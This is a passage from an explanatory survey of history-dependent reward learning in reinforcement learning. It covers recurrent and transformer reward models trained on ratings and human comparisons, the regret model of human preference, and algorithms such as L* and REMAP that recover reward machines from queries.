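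The stuck runs predicted more negative rewards, although the true rewards in this task are never negative. The researchers had already changed the head to favour positive outputs for this reason. This helped, but it also relied on information that may not be available when people supply the ratings.

### The trained model as reward and memory

After training the reward model, Early and colleagues placed it between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent received the model's reward and saw the model's hidden state alongside the environment state. This is the state augmentation described earlier, except that the memory is learned from ratings instead of specified by a designer.

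The researchers judged all agents by the true reward and compared them with two groups that trained on it directly. One group also saw the true hidden state, such as whether the agent had the key. The other saw only the ordinary state and performed poorly, like the two-room robot without a record of its first trip.

Among agents trained on learned rewards, those using the skip-connection LSTM came closest to the performance of agents with the true reward and hidden state. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTMs learned to land and stay on the pad, but only those using the skip-connection version reliably learned to hover. They earned about 200 points from hovering, while the other agents earned almost none. The return-only LSTM predicted returns most accurately on this task, so predicting ratings accurately was not enough to train a good policy.

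On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents using the skip-connection LSTM even outperformed agents that trained with the true reward and hidden state. This sounds impossible, since the true reward also determined the final score. But an agent with limited training may learn faster from a reward that guides it towards the goal. In Lunar Lander, the learned model

- gave more reward in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft was less likely to fall out,
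- gave some reward along the route from the pad to the hover zone, and
- slightly penalized positions near the edges of the environment, where flying out of bounds would end the episode.

None of these features was in the true reward. They helped because they happened to encourage better behaviour, but errors in another learned reward might not. Early and colleagues also suggest that the agent could use the learned hidden states more easily than the true ones. A fully trained agent with the true reward and all the relevant information could not do worse than one trained on an approximation.

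### What did the hidden state contain?

Each hidden state had only two dimensions, so Early and colleagues could plot it directly. In the best skip-connection model for Timer, the points lay along a curve ordered by time, with fewer points near step 50, when the reward for the treasure changes from negative to positive. For Key, the points formed separate groups for agents with and without the key. For Lunar Lander, they were grouped by whether the craft had completed its 50 steps on the pad.

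The researchers also wrote trajectories by hand to test whether the hidden state changed at the right moments. In Charger, they compared an agent that charged for a suitable time with agents that charged for too long or not long enough. The true returns were 44.2, 30.0 and 33.6. In all three cases, the position of the hidden state reflected the charge level.

One of these tests exposed an error in the Key model. When an agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed there, the hidden state gradually moved into the region for agents that had the key, and the model began to give unearned rewards. Early and colleagues suspect the training data caused this. They had selected many trajectories that reached the treasure with the key, but had not made sure to include ones that reached it without the key, so time spent in the treasure zone predicted possession of the key. An agent could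 exploit this spurious feature by waiting in the treasure zone instead of fetching the key.

Average test error did not reveal the problem, because the test data came from the same selection process. The hand-written trajectory revealed it, but the researchers knew to try that trajectory only because they understood the true task.

### Noisy ratings and real raters

To imitate unreliable raters, Early and colleagues swapped returns between some of the trajectories in the training data. This keeps the overall distribution of ratings the same but attaches some ratings to the wrong behaviour. On the four navigation tasks, they increased the share of swapped ratings from zero to one half.

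The skip-connection LSTM remained the most accurate design in most cases. On every measure except the step error in Timer, it was more accurate at noise levels below 0.3 than the memoryless network trained on perfect ratings. Ignoring history therefore did more harm than a considerable amount of random error in these tasks, which the researchers had designed to depend on history.

Random exchanges, however, are a relatively easy kind of noise for a model to handle, because they have no consistent relation to the behaviour. A person who always gives higher ratings to faster robots makes a systematic error, and a flexible model may learn it as part of the reward. Early and colleagues also note that people find it easier to compare episodes than to give numerical returns, and that collecting many judgments is expensive. Their experiments used thousands of exact returns for each task.

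The same networks could learn from comparisons by using their predicted returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. Early and colleagues left this to future work, and other researchers have since tested history-dependent models on human comparisons.

### Coarser ratings and other ways of adding up

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces numerical returns with a small number of ordered categories, like star ratings, which are easier for people to give. The rating depends on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may depend on history too. But the method assumes a known list of features for each trajectory, so the designer has to choose what to remember. In the two-room example, the designer would have to include a feature such as "visited both rooms".

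*Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) also uses human knowledge to decide what to remember. In its health application, several exercise suggestions during a day jointly affect one reward at the end of the day. An expert's diagram of causes and effects is used to choose what the state should contain. This avoids learning a memory from scratch, but it depends on the diagram being right.

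A bag can also cover part of an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) consider feedback on consecutive stretches of behaviour, such as sections of a drive. They use a transformer to divide each stretch's score among its steps, using both earlier and later steps in the stretch as context. Existing methods performed worse as the stretches grew longer, since each score then covered more steps.

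Early and colleagues' objective assumes that a rating is a sum of step rewards, even though each reward may depend on history. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, relax this by giving each step a learned weight:

R̂ = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ.

The reward r̂ₜ depends on events up to step t, while the weight wₜ can depend on the whole stretch. A memorable moment can therefore count for more than others, as the peak-end rule predicts. The weights average 1, so equal weights give the ordinary sum of the rewards.

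They tested the model on simulated robots and control tasks, using three other ways to combine step rewards into a score. For a stretch with step rewards of 1, 1 and 4, these give the following scores:

- **Sum of squares:** 1 + 1 + 16 = 18.
- **Square of the sum:** 6² = 36.
- **Soft maximum:** about 12, because almost all the weight falls on the largest reward and the result scales with the number of steps.

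The ordinary sum would be 6. Agents using the weighted model outperformed those using earlier methods in most environments. When the score was an ordinary sum, they did about as well as agents using the best earlier method, and the learned weights stayed close to 1. When the score was the soft maximum, the weights peaked near the steps with the highest true rewards.

Like Early and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used a program to calculate all scores. The underlying step rewards depended only on the current state and action, so the tests mainly checked whether a model could combine rewards, not whether it could remember an earlier event such as collecting a key. Their formulation gives the policy only the current state, which would not be enough in the two-room example even if the reward model were perfect.

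A transformer does not automatically take the order of steps into account. The transformer in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) learns step rewards from returns at the end of episodes, but by default it treats the steps as an unordered collection. It could recognize that a robot visited rooms A and B, but it would need positional encoding, which adds information about where each step occurred, to recognize that the robot visited A first. The paper recommends positional encoding for history-dependent rewards but does not use it in its experiments.

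### Finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply multiple instance learning to mathematical solutions written by language models. Each bag is a complete solution, and each instance is a prefix (the solution up to a certain step). The only label is whether the final answer is correct. They assume that a solution is wrong if any step contains an error, and that every prefix after the first error is wrong too.

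Jia and colleagues tried the obvious approach of predicting an error probability for each prefix and taking the maximum as the prediction for the whole solution. The model gave useful predictions only for the last prefix, because that prefix contains the entire solution and the model could predict the label from it while ignoring the earlier ones. The return-only LSTM has a similar weakness, since its training loss also depends only on a prediction based on the whole trajectory.

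Their solution is a weighted average in which higher error probabilities receive more weight:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

A lower temperature α gives the largest probabilities more weight. If the error probabilities for four prefixes are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The weighted average is about 0.65 with α = 1 and about 0.89 with α = 0.2. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the result.

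Jia and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires models to find the first error in mathematical solutions. The F1 scores here combine accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, their method averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method trained from final answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9.

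The method still depends on some information about individual steps, because α was chosen using one part of ProcessBench, which labels the first error in a solution. Final answers are also imperfect labels, because a language model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and every prefix of that solution is then labeled correct in the training data.

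## Do history-dependent models predict human comparisons better?

In tests with simulated ratings, reward models with memory beat a memoryless network on tasks that required memory. Human labels are a harder test because they are usually comparisons of clips a few seconds long, and nobody knows in advance whether people took history into account. In the first large test on human comparisons, history-dependent models predicted better. A better-tuned memoryless network later matched them on most of the same tasks, and results on newer data are mixed.

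### Fitting a memory to short clips

A recurrent model processes each clip from its first step, updating its hidden state as it goes, and adds up the predicted rewards. The totals for the two clips go into the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The only difference is that each predicted reward can now depend on earlier steps in the clip.

The hidden state causes more trouble. Early and colleagues reset it at the start of each episode, when nothing has happened yet. A clip may begin mid-episode, when the robot may already have visited room A. Starting every clip from the same blank hidden state is reasonable if the person saw only the clip, since they don't know what came before either. But the model then learns how people judge clips, while the agent needs rewards for whole episodes.

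Suppose the two-room robot makes six trips per episode, and a person compares clips of two trips, judging each clip as if it were the whole episode. A recurrent model can fit these comparisons by giving a reward of 1 when a clip has covered both rooms. If the model then carries its memory through the full episode ABABAB, it enters the state *both* on the second trip. No training clip included a trip after both rooms had been covered, so the model's rewards for the last four trips are arbitrary.

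A common alternative is a sliding window. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) trained a transformer on 100-step clips. At each step of policy training, the transformer received the latest 100 steps and predicted the reward for the last one. *PrefMMT* (2024) does the same with its own window length. This keeps the input as long as the training clips, but the reward can't depend on anything older than the window. Suppose a window covers two trips and earns 1 if it contains both rooms. ABABAB then earns 5, because every trip after the first completes such a window, while AAAAAB earns only 1. A person who wants each room inspected once would value the two episodes equally.

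The policy may also lack access to the history that the reward depends on. Kim and colleagues trained policies that saw only the current state. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call this theoretically inconsistent with a history-dependent reward. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input, the transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 on maze tasks and from 84 to 77 on walking and hopping tasks. They suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited only the version without this input. A single number also holds less information about the past than the full hidden state that Early and colleagues gave their agents.

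### The first head-to-head test

Kim and colleagues compared their transformer with a memoryless network and with an LSTM based on Early and colleagues' design. The twelve tasks involved steering a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze), making simulated robots walk or hop, and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers labelled the clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. Agents then learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour (offline reinforcement learning).

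The scores below measure the resulting policies by the benchmark's own reward. In the first two groups of tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The "scripted" rows come from a control experiment in which a program always chose the clip with the higher total benchmark reward.

| Tasks | Labels | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer |
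|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AntMaze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human labels, the transformer had the highest average in every group, but unlike the memoryless network, it learns how much weight to give each step as well as using history. The LSTM is a cleaner test of memory because it adds up its rewards with equal weights, and its results are much weaker. Its small lead over the memoryless network in AntMaze came from one of the four mazes, where it scored 63 against 31. It did worse than the memoryless network on both large mazes and on the robot arm.

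Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories from the trained AntMaze agents, without knowing which reward each agent had been trained on, and more often preferred those from agents trained with the transformer. In another demonstration, a hopping robot learned to do a double backflip from 300 human comparisons, while an agent with a memoryless reward failed. Memory should help with this task because the value of a landing depends on how many rotations came before it.

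### A better memoryless network

Hejna and Sadigh reused the human labels for eight of the twelve tasks, leaving out AntMaze. They tuned the memoryless reward model more carefully and trained it on random sections of the clips as well as on whole clips. They consider training on random sections unsuitable for history-dependent models, which lose part of their input when the start of a clip is cut off.

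Averaged over the eight tasks, the memoryless network scored 68 in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 84 in Hejna and Sadigh's, compared with 79 for the transformer and 70 for the LSTM. Most of the improvement came from the two hopping tasks, where the scores rose from 12 to 70 and from 58 to 103. Better training therefore raised the memoryless score by more than the transformer's original lead, so most of the transformer's apparent advantage outside the mazes could have come from a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't show that the memoryless model is better, because Hejna and Sadigh took the transformer's scores from the earlier paper and didn't tune it again.

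### Crowdworkers and a larger benchmark

For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from about 100 crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers compared clips of 200 steps, or 50 steps for tasks with a simulated hand, giving 2,000 comparisons per task. The researchers then trained policies with three offline learning algorithms, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC. Each table cell gives the average policy score for the memoryless network, then for a transformer modelled on Kim and colleagues'.

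| Algorithm | Walking, hopping and running | AntMaze | Simulated hand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IQL | 73 / 69 | 56 / 56 | 49 / 54 |
| CQL | 50 / 56 | 37 / 50 | 40 / 42 |
| TD3BC | 52 / 72 | 24 / 25 | 2 / 6 |

The transformer did better than the memoryless network in most cells, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgment. But with IQL, the algorithm that performed best overall, the memoryless network led on the first group of tasks, and the two models tied in AntMaze, where Kim and colleagues had found a 29-point gap with the same algorithm.

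Single tasks also strongly affect these averages, which come from only three training runs each. With IQL, the transformer scored 23 on one hopping task where the memoryless network scored 87. Without that task, the transformer would have led its group. Its lead on the simulated hand came mostly from a hammering task on which the memoryless network's results varied widely between runs.

The way an algorithm uses the learned scores may also affect such results. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) note that a comparison constrains only the total score of a clip, while most algorithms use the scores of single steps. Their method instead weights every action in a clip by the whole clip's score. It consistently outperformed earlier methods in experiments with simulated robots. A gap between two reward models may therefore partly reflect how well their single-step scores suit the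 policy-learning algorithm, not only how well the models predict comparisons.

### What could produce a gain?

These head-to-head tests rank reward models by policy return, not by how often they predict held-out choices. The benchmark return is a sum of current-state rewards, so learning a real history-dependent preference would not raise a model's ranking unless it also happened to increase that return.

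A history-dependent model can outperform a memoryless one even when the labels don't depend on history. The scripted labels were based only on sums of current-state rewards, but the transformer still beat the memoryless network by 24 points in AntMaze, compared with 29 points on human labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history-dependent model learns a reward that guides the agent better during training, which is useful but isn't evidence about how people judge trajectories.

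The walking and hopping tasks offer better evidence for human history dependence. There the transformer led by 21 points with human labels and by less than 1 with scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues' results with TD3BC look similar, since the memoryless network led 75 to 63 with scripted labels but trailed 52 to 72 with human labels. Their IQL results don't show this pattern, as the memoryless network led by about 4 points with either kind of label. However, human labels also contain mistakes and disagreements, which might harm one network more than another.

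Network size is another possible cause. Hejna and Sadigh count about 2.9 million learned parameters in the complete system with the transformer, 509,000 with the LSTM and 348,000 with the memoryless network. A larger network may fit a complicated reward more closely even if that reward depends only on the current state. Training a memoryless network of the same size as the transformer, and tuning both with equal effort, could separate the effect of size from that of memory.

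A memory can also make up for missing state variables. If the state records a robot's position but not its speed, a history-dependent model can infer the speed from two successive positions. It would predict comparisons better than a memoryless model even if people cared only about the current speed. The double backflip may be a similar case, because adding a count of rotations to the state would let a current-state reward recognize the second flip. Giving the memoryless network the suspected missing variable, or the last few observations, would test this explanation.

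The instructions to labellers also shaped the judgments. Both Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues told people to prefer a robot that walks normally to one that is about to fall, even if the second travels further. A model that remembers a stumble may apply this rule better to a whole clip. The result would then partly reflect the researchers' rule rather than the labellers' own preferences.

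### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People may disagree with a sum of rewards for a reason that involves no memory at all. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s onwards.

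Suppose each step costs 1 point until a robot reaches its goal, and two clips start five steps away. In the first, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second, it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person will choose the first clip 50% of the time if it uses summed reward, and 98% of the time if it uses negative regret.

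The paper tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with rewards presented as amounts of money, and then compared short clips of its route. The average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, where random guessing gives 0.69. These losses measure prediction directly, unlike the policy scores above, but neither model has a memory. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

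Regret can explain some of the disagreements that Kim and colleagues attribute to people's understanding of context. In one of their examples, a person considered which way the maze robot was moving, while the scripted labeller did not. The benchmark gives a reward only near the goal, so its reward doesn't distinguish approaching the goal from moving away from it. Regret makes that distinction using the current state and action.

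A memoryless network can represent regret exactly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) expresses negative regret as a sum of advantages, where the advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. If people judge by regret, standard training on comparisons learns an approximation of the advantage, even though researchers call it a reward. But the advantage depends on everything that could happen next, including routes around walls, so it may be a more complicated function than the original reward. A larger network with memory could therefore fit it better without using that memory for anything the person remembered.

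In a related model from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people add the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. A network that scores each step separately has no information about which step is last, so in general it can't add this bonus when clips start in different states. A network with a memory can count the steps in clips of fixed length and add the bonus at the end. It would then predict choices better, even though people are considering the future rather than the past.

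### Reordering the same steps

A more direct test is to show people two clips with the same steps in different orders. Reordering doesn't change the sum of current-state rewards, so if people judge by that sum, they should choose each clip half the time. This prediction holds for any current-state reward function and any network size. It also holds for regret, which is a sum of advantages, and for a bonus based on the final state if both clips end in the same state.

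The test requires an environment where steps can be reordered. In most tasks, swapping two steps would make the robot jump from one place to another, but in the two-room example every trip starts and ends in the corridor. If a person wants A inspected before B, the test compares AB with BA. If they value the better order 1 point more than the other, they have a 73% chance of choosing it. About 35 independent comparisons would then be enough to detect the difference from 50% with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

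However, a preference for one order doesn't have to come from memory. Discounting makes early steps count for more, so a discounted sum can favour AB over BA. A test for memory also needs steps that look the same to the person in both orders. If a battery light is on in only one version and the state doesn't record it, the person may be responding to the light.

Indifference to order wouldn't prove that history is irrelevant either. Our original evaluator wants both rooms inspected and likes AB and BA equally, so reordering the trips wouldn't reveal that history matters to them. A second test, which changes only the last trip, would reveal it. Under an additive reward, people should prefer AB to AA as strongly as they prefer BB to BA, because both comparisons replace a last trip to A with one to B. But the evaluator prefers AB to AA and BA to BB, which no additive reward allows, with or without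 discounting.

No published study of reward learning appears to have run the reordering test on people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), each participant compared 35 to 50 pairs of three-action clips, some chosen to distinguish the summed-reward model of preferences from the regret model. A similar study could include reordered pairs.

There is some reason to expect the order of steps to affect people's ratings. *PREFAB* (2026), which concerns people labelling their own emotions, cites evidence that the peak-end rule strongly influences judgments made after the event. If endings carry extra weight, moving the best step to the end should raise a clip's rating. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched a video of virtual robots and then said how much of an extra 1,000 yen they would give to one of them. They offered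 an average of 512 yen after a video designed to have a positive peak and ending, and 409 yen after one designed to have negative ones (p = 0.039). The experiment measured generosity towards a robot, so it does not show whether people would prefer one ordering over another when comparing trajectories.

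## Can a reward machine be recovered by asking for comparisons?

If a person's preferences follow a reward machine and the person never makes a mistake, an algorithm can recover the smallest such machine exactly, mostly by asking which of two sequences is better. A recurrent network has no such guarantee, because training can produce the wrong memory even with perfect data. The algorithm's guarantee depends on choosing its own questions, and some of them are much harder for a person to answer than a comparison.

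### Learners that observe the reward

Most earlier methods assume that the learner sees the reward at every step. In the method of Xu and colleagues, an agent acts using a guessed reward machine. Whenever an episode's rewards differ from the machine's predictions, the algorithm saves the episode's event labels and rewards. It then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces every saved episode, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether one state is enough, then two, and so on. The method requires the smallest machine because one with a separate state for every saved history would fit the data but predict nothing new.

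Deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the saved episodes is NP-complete, so the search can be slow. The learned machine can still make training much shorter. In the driving task described earlier, the agent found an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two standard methods still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the machine from an expert's behaviour, without using rewards or event labels. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. For example, a courier who turns left at a junction before collecting a parcel and right afterwards must be tracking whether they have it. The method requires an expert who performs the task optimally. Many people can judge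 a robot's work but can't do the task themselves or state a reward for every step.

### How L* works

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, the algorithm that most methods for learning finite-state machines by asking questions are modeled on. In the original version of L*, the unknown machine accepts some sequences and rejects the rest. A teacher, which may be a person or a program, answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query presents a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample, a sequence that the proposed machine misclassifies.

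L* relies on the fact that two histories need different states if some continuation leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. Suppose the machine should accept a sequence once the robot has visited both rooms, A and B. The continuation B separates the history A from the empty history, because AB covers both rooms and B alone does not. No continuation separates A from AA, so they can share a state. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) explains that the smallest machine has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation separates.

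Since there are infinitely many histories, L* works with a finite observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each cell records whether the machine accepts the history followed by the continuation. The algorithm provisionally treats histories with identical rows as leading to the same state.

L* can turn the table into a machine once the table is closed and consistent. It is *closed* if extending any main history by one event gives a row that some main history already has. Otherwise, a transition in the machine would lead to a missing state, so L* adds the extended history to the main ones. The table is *consistent* if any two main histories with identical rows still have identical rows after the same next event. If they don't, the two histories lead to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

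Once both conditions hold, each distinct row becomes a state and L* makes an equivalence query. A counterexample adds new rows, and the process repeats. L* finishes in polynomial time, and Angluin proved that neither membership queries nor equivalence queries are enough for this on their own. For example, if a machine accepts just one sequence of 20 room visits, a learner using only membership queries might have to try nearly all of the more than one million possible sequences.

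### Comparisons in place of answers

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces membership queries with preference queries. Its algorithm, REMAP, learns a machine that outputs a value from a known list after each sequence. Comparisons make it harder to fill in the table cells, because the learner can know that AB is better than A without knowing the value of either.

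REMAP therefore fills the cells with variables. Each answer becomes a constraint, such as T(AB) > T(A) or T(A) = T(B), where T stands for the unknown value of a sequence. When the teacher says that two sequences are equally good, REMAP replaces their variables with a single one throughout the table, a step called unification. Any two variables that remain have a strict order, so there can be no more variables than possible outputs.

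After unification, REMAP can determine whether two rows are identical without using any of the numbers, so it can check that the table is closed and consistent as L* does. It collects the comparisons by running a standard sorting algorithm on the sequences and querying the teacher whenever the algorithm needs to compare two of them.

The finished table gives the states and the transitions between them, with symbols as outputs. A constraint solver chooses a value for each symbol from the list so that all the constraints are satisfied, and REMAP submits the resulting machine to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample *and its correct value*, which REMAP adds to the constraints.

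### REMAP on the two-room machine

REMAP attaches outputs to states, whereas a simple reward machine attaches them to transitions, but converting between the two is easy. In the robot example, the output can be 0 until the robot has seen both rooms and 1 from then on, with the reward for each trip equal to the change in output. Episodes can now have any length, because the algorithm's queries include sequences longer than the original two trips.

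The table starts with the empty history and its extensions A and B. None of them covers both rooms, so the person calls them equally good and all three get the symbol x. The table is closed and consistent, so it gives a one-state machine. The value of x is still undetermined. If the solver picks 0, the machine assigns 0 to every sequence, and the teacher might respond with the counterexample AB, whose value is 1.

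REMAP adds A and AB to the main histories and asks for more comparisons. AB gets a new symbol, y, which is greater than x. Since y is 1, x must be 0. The table is now inconsistent, because the empty history and A have the same row, but adding B gives x in one case and y in the other. REMAP adds a column for the continuation B:

| History | No continuation | Then B |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Empty | x | x |
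| A | x | y |
| AB | y | y |

This gives three states. The row for B is the same as the row for the empty history, so the machine ignores a first visit to B. It gives the right value for AB but not for BA, which the teacher can return as the next counterexample. With B and BA among the main histories, the table is inconsistent again. The empty history and B have the same row, but a visit to A gives x after the empty history and y after B. A column for the continuation A separates them:

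| History | No continuation | Then B | Then A | State |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | *none* |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | *A only* |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | *B only* |
| AB, BA | 1 | 1 | 1 | *both* |

AB and BA have the same row, so they share a state. The machine now has the correct four states, and the third equivalence query succeeds. The table and its one-event extensions involve 23 different sequences, some four trips long. Sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons. L* would fill the same table with 23 membership queries.

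### Guarantees and cost

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always stops with the smallest correct machine. Each counterexample either leads to at least one new state or determines the value of another symbol, so a machine with n states and k possible outputs needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. The limit for the two-room machine is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, and the run above used three.

The number of comparisons is at most of order mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. The table contains on the order of mn² sequences, and the logarithm comes from sorting them. This formula treats the number of possible events as a constant, but the table grows with that number because it must extend every main history by every event. Ten named facts allow up to 1,024 event labels. The two-room example has only two labels because the robot always visits exactly one room.

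An exact equivalence query is impossible if the teacher has no explicit machine to compare with the learner's. The alternative is to test the proposed machine on random sequences. For the kth equivalence query, where k now counts the queries, the required number of sequences is at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2).

With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn from the same distribution. If ε and d are both 5%, the first check needs 74 sequences and the fifth needs 130. All five checks together could take 510.

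This guarantee provides little assurance about sequences that are rare in the random sample. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, sequences averaged five events, and each event was equally likely. Suppose a learned two-room machine is wrong only for episodes that begin with ten visits to A. About one random sequence in 7,600 would begin that way, so 500 samples would reveal the error only about 6% of the time. But an agent trained on the machine could start every episode with ten visits to A if the error increased its reward for doing so.

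Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks in OfficeWorld, where an agent delivers coffee and mail or patrols rooms, and ten in CraftWorld, a simplified version of Minecraft. The teacher was a program that knew the true machine. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP found the correct machine every time, as the proof guarantees. They ran the sampling version 100 times per task. As the number of samples in each check grew, the share of correct machines approached 100%, and agents trained on the learned machines lost less reward.

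With exact equivalence queries, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.21 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the final table. This fit only makes sense for larger tables. For the 23 two-room sequences it gives 15 comparisons, fewer than any sorting method would need. For 1,000 sequences it gives about 1,460, while L* would need 1,000 membership queries. REMAP therefore needs more queries than L*, and is worth using only if comparisons are easier or more reliable than membership queries.

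### What the teacher has to know

The equivalence queries undo some of this advantage. A person who tells the learner that BA should have a value of 1 gives an absolute judgment, which comparisons were supposed to avoid. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because someone still has to check the machine's output for each sampled sequence.

In the two-room run, the correct value adds little. Once the learner has the constraint that x is less than y, x must be 0 and y must be 1, because those are the only possible outputs. With a longer list of outputs, several assignments may fit the constraints until every value has appeared. Hsiung and colleagues also describe weaker feedback, such as only marking the learner's value as wrong, but their proofs and experiments use the correct value.

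A more basic problem is *what* the teacher compares. REMAP needs to know which sequence leaves the machine with the higher output, and in the experiments that output is the reward for the last step. People comparing two episodes usually consider everything that happened. Imagine a patrol robot that earns 1 point whenever it has covered both rooms and then starts again:

| Sequence | Last reward | Total reward |
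|---|:---:|:---:|
| AB | 1 | 1 |
| ABA | 0 | 1 |
| ABAB | 1 | 2 |

REMAP's teacher would rank AB and ABAB equally and ABA below them. A person who cares about total reward would prefer ABAB and see no difference between AB and ABA.

The two-room run avoided this problem by using the total reward so far as the output. That works when the total can take only a few values. The patrol robot's total can grow without limit, so no finite-state machine can output it. Someone who answered REMAP's questions about the patrol robot by comparing totals would prefer ABABAB to ABAB, ABAB to AB, and AB to A. These preferences require four different values, but the solver can use only 0 and 1, so it would find no solution.

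Some of the questions would also be strange for a person to answer. The person may have to judge whether doing nothing is as good as visiting room A, or even consider combinations of facts that can't occur, such as being in both rooms at once. If the person needs to watch the behaviour, somebody must also produce a video or simulation of each sequence.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) drops equivalence queries because people without formal training may be unable to answer them. The learner keeps every candidate of limited size that is consistent with the answers so far. It picks two candidates and finds a sequence on which they differ, and the teacher says whether that sequence is acceptable. In the two-room run, the three-state machine and the correct one differ on BA, so the person would only have to judge BA. The learner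 can also restrict its questions to sequences that are possible in the environment.

The disadvantage is that the learner must store all the candidates and can find the right one only if the set includes it. Roy and Huang's tests had up to 5.1 million candidates. These were temporal-logic formulas instead of reward machines, and the teacher, again a program, rated single sequences instead of comparing them.

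### Choosing between membership and preference queries

A learner can also use both membership queries and comparisons, choosing between them by cost. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) develops this approach, which first appeared in a 2023 paper by Shah and three co-authors. The aim is to learn which sequences are acceptable, so the resulting machine accepts or rejects sequences instead of emitting rewards. Shah cites earlier studies in which people found comparisons easier than membership queries and answered them more accurately.

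To use comparisons, the method assumes that a person never prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. If the person prefers AB to A, the learner can rule out every machine that accepts A and rejects AB. But both sequences could still be acceptable, or both unacceptable. A comparison therefore usually eliminates fewer machines than a membership query, and the learner needs some absolute judgments to find the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable sequences.

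The designer sets a penalty for each type of question. In each round, the algorithm finds one promising question of each type and estimates how many candidate machines the possible answers would eliminate. It chooses between the two questions by combining a pessimistic rule, which assumes the least helpful answer, with a rule based on how useful each type has been so far. In one test, a robot had to learn to dry itself after touching water and before recharging. As the penalty for membership queries rose, the algorithm asked for roughly two more comparisons for each membership query it avoided.

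Shah also tested the method on the Tomita languages, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting sequences of two symbols. The table shows the average number of questions when a membership query has eight times the weight of a comparison. The last two columns multiply these numbers by their weights and leave out equivalence queries, which both methods used in equal numbers.

| Language | Membership queries only | Mixed: membership | Mixed: comparisons | Cost, membership only | Cost, mixed |
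|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

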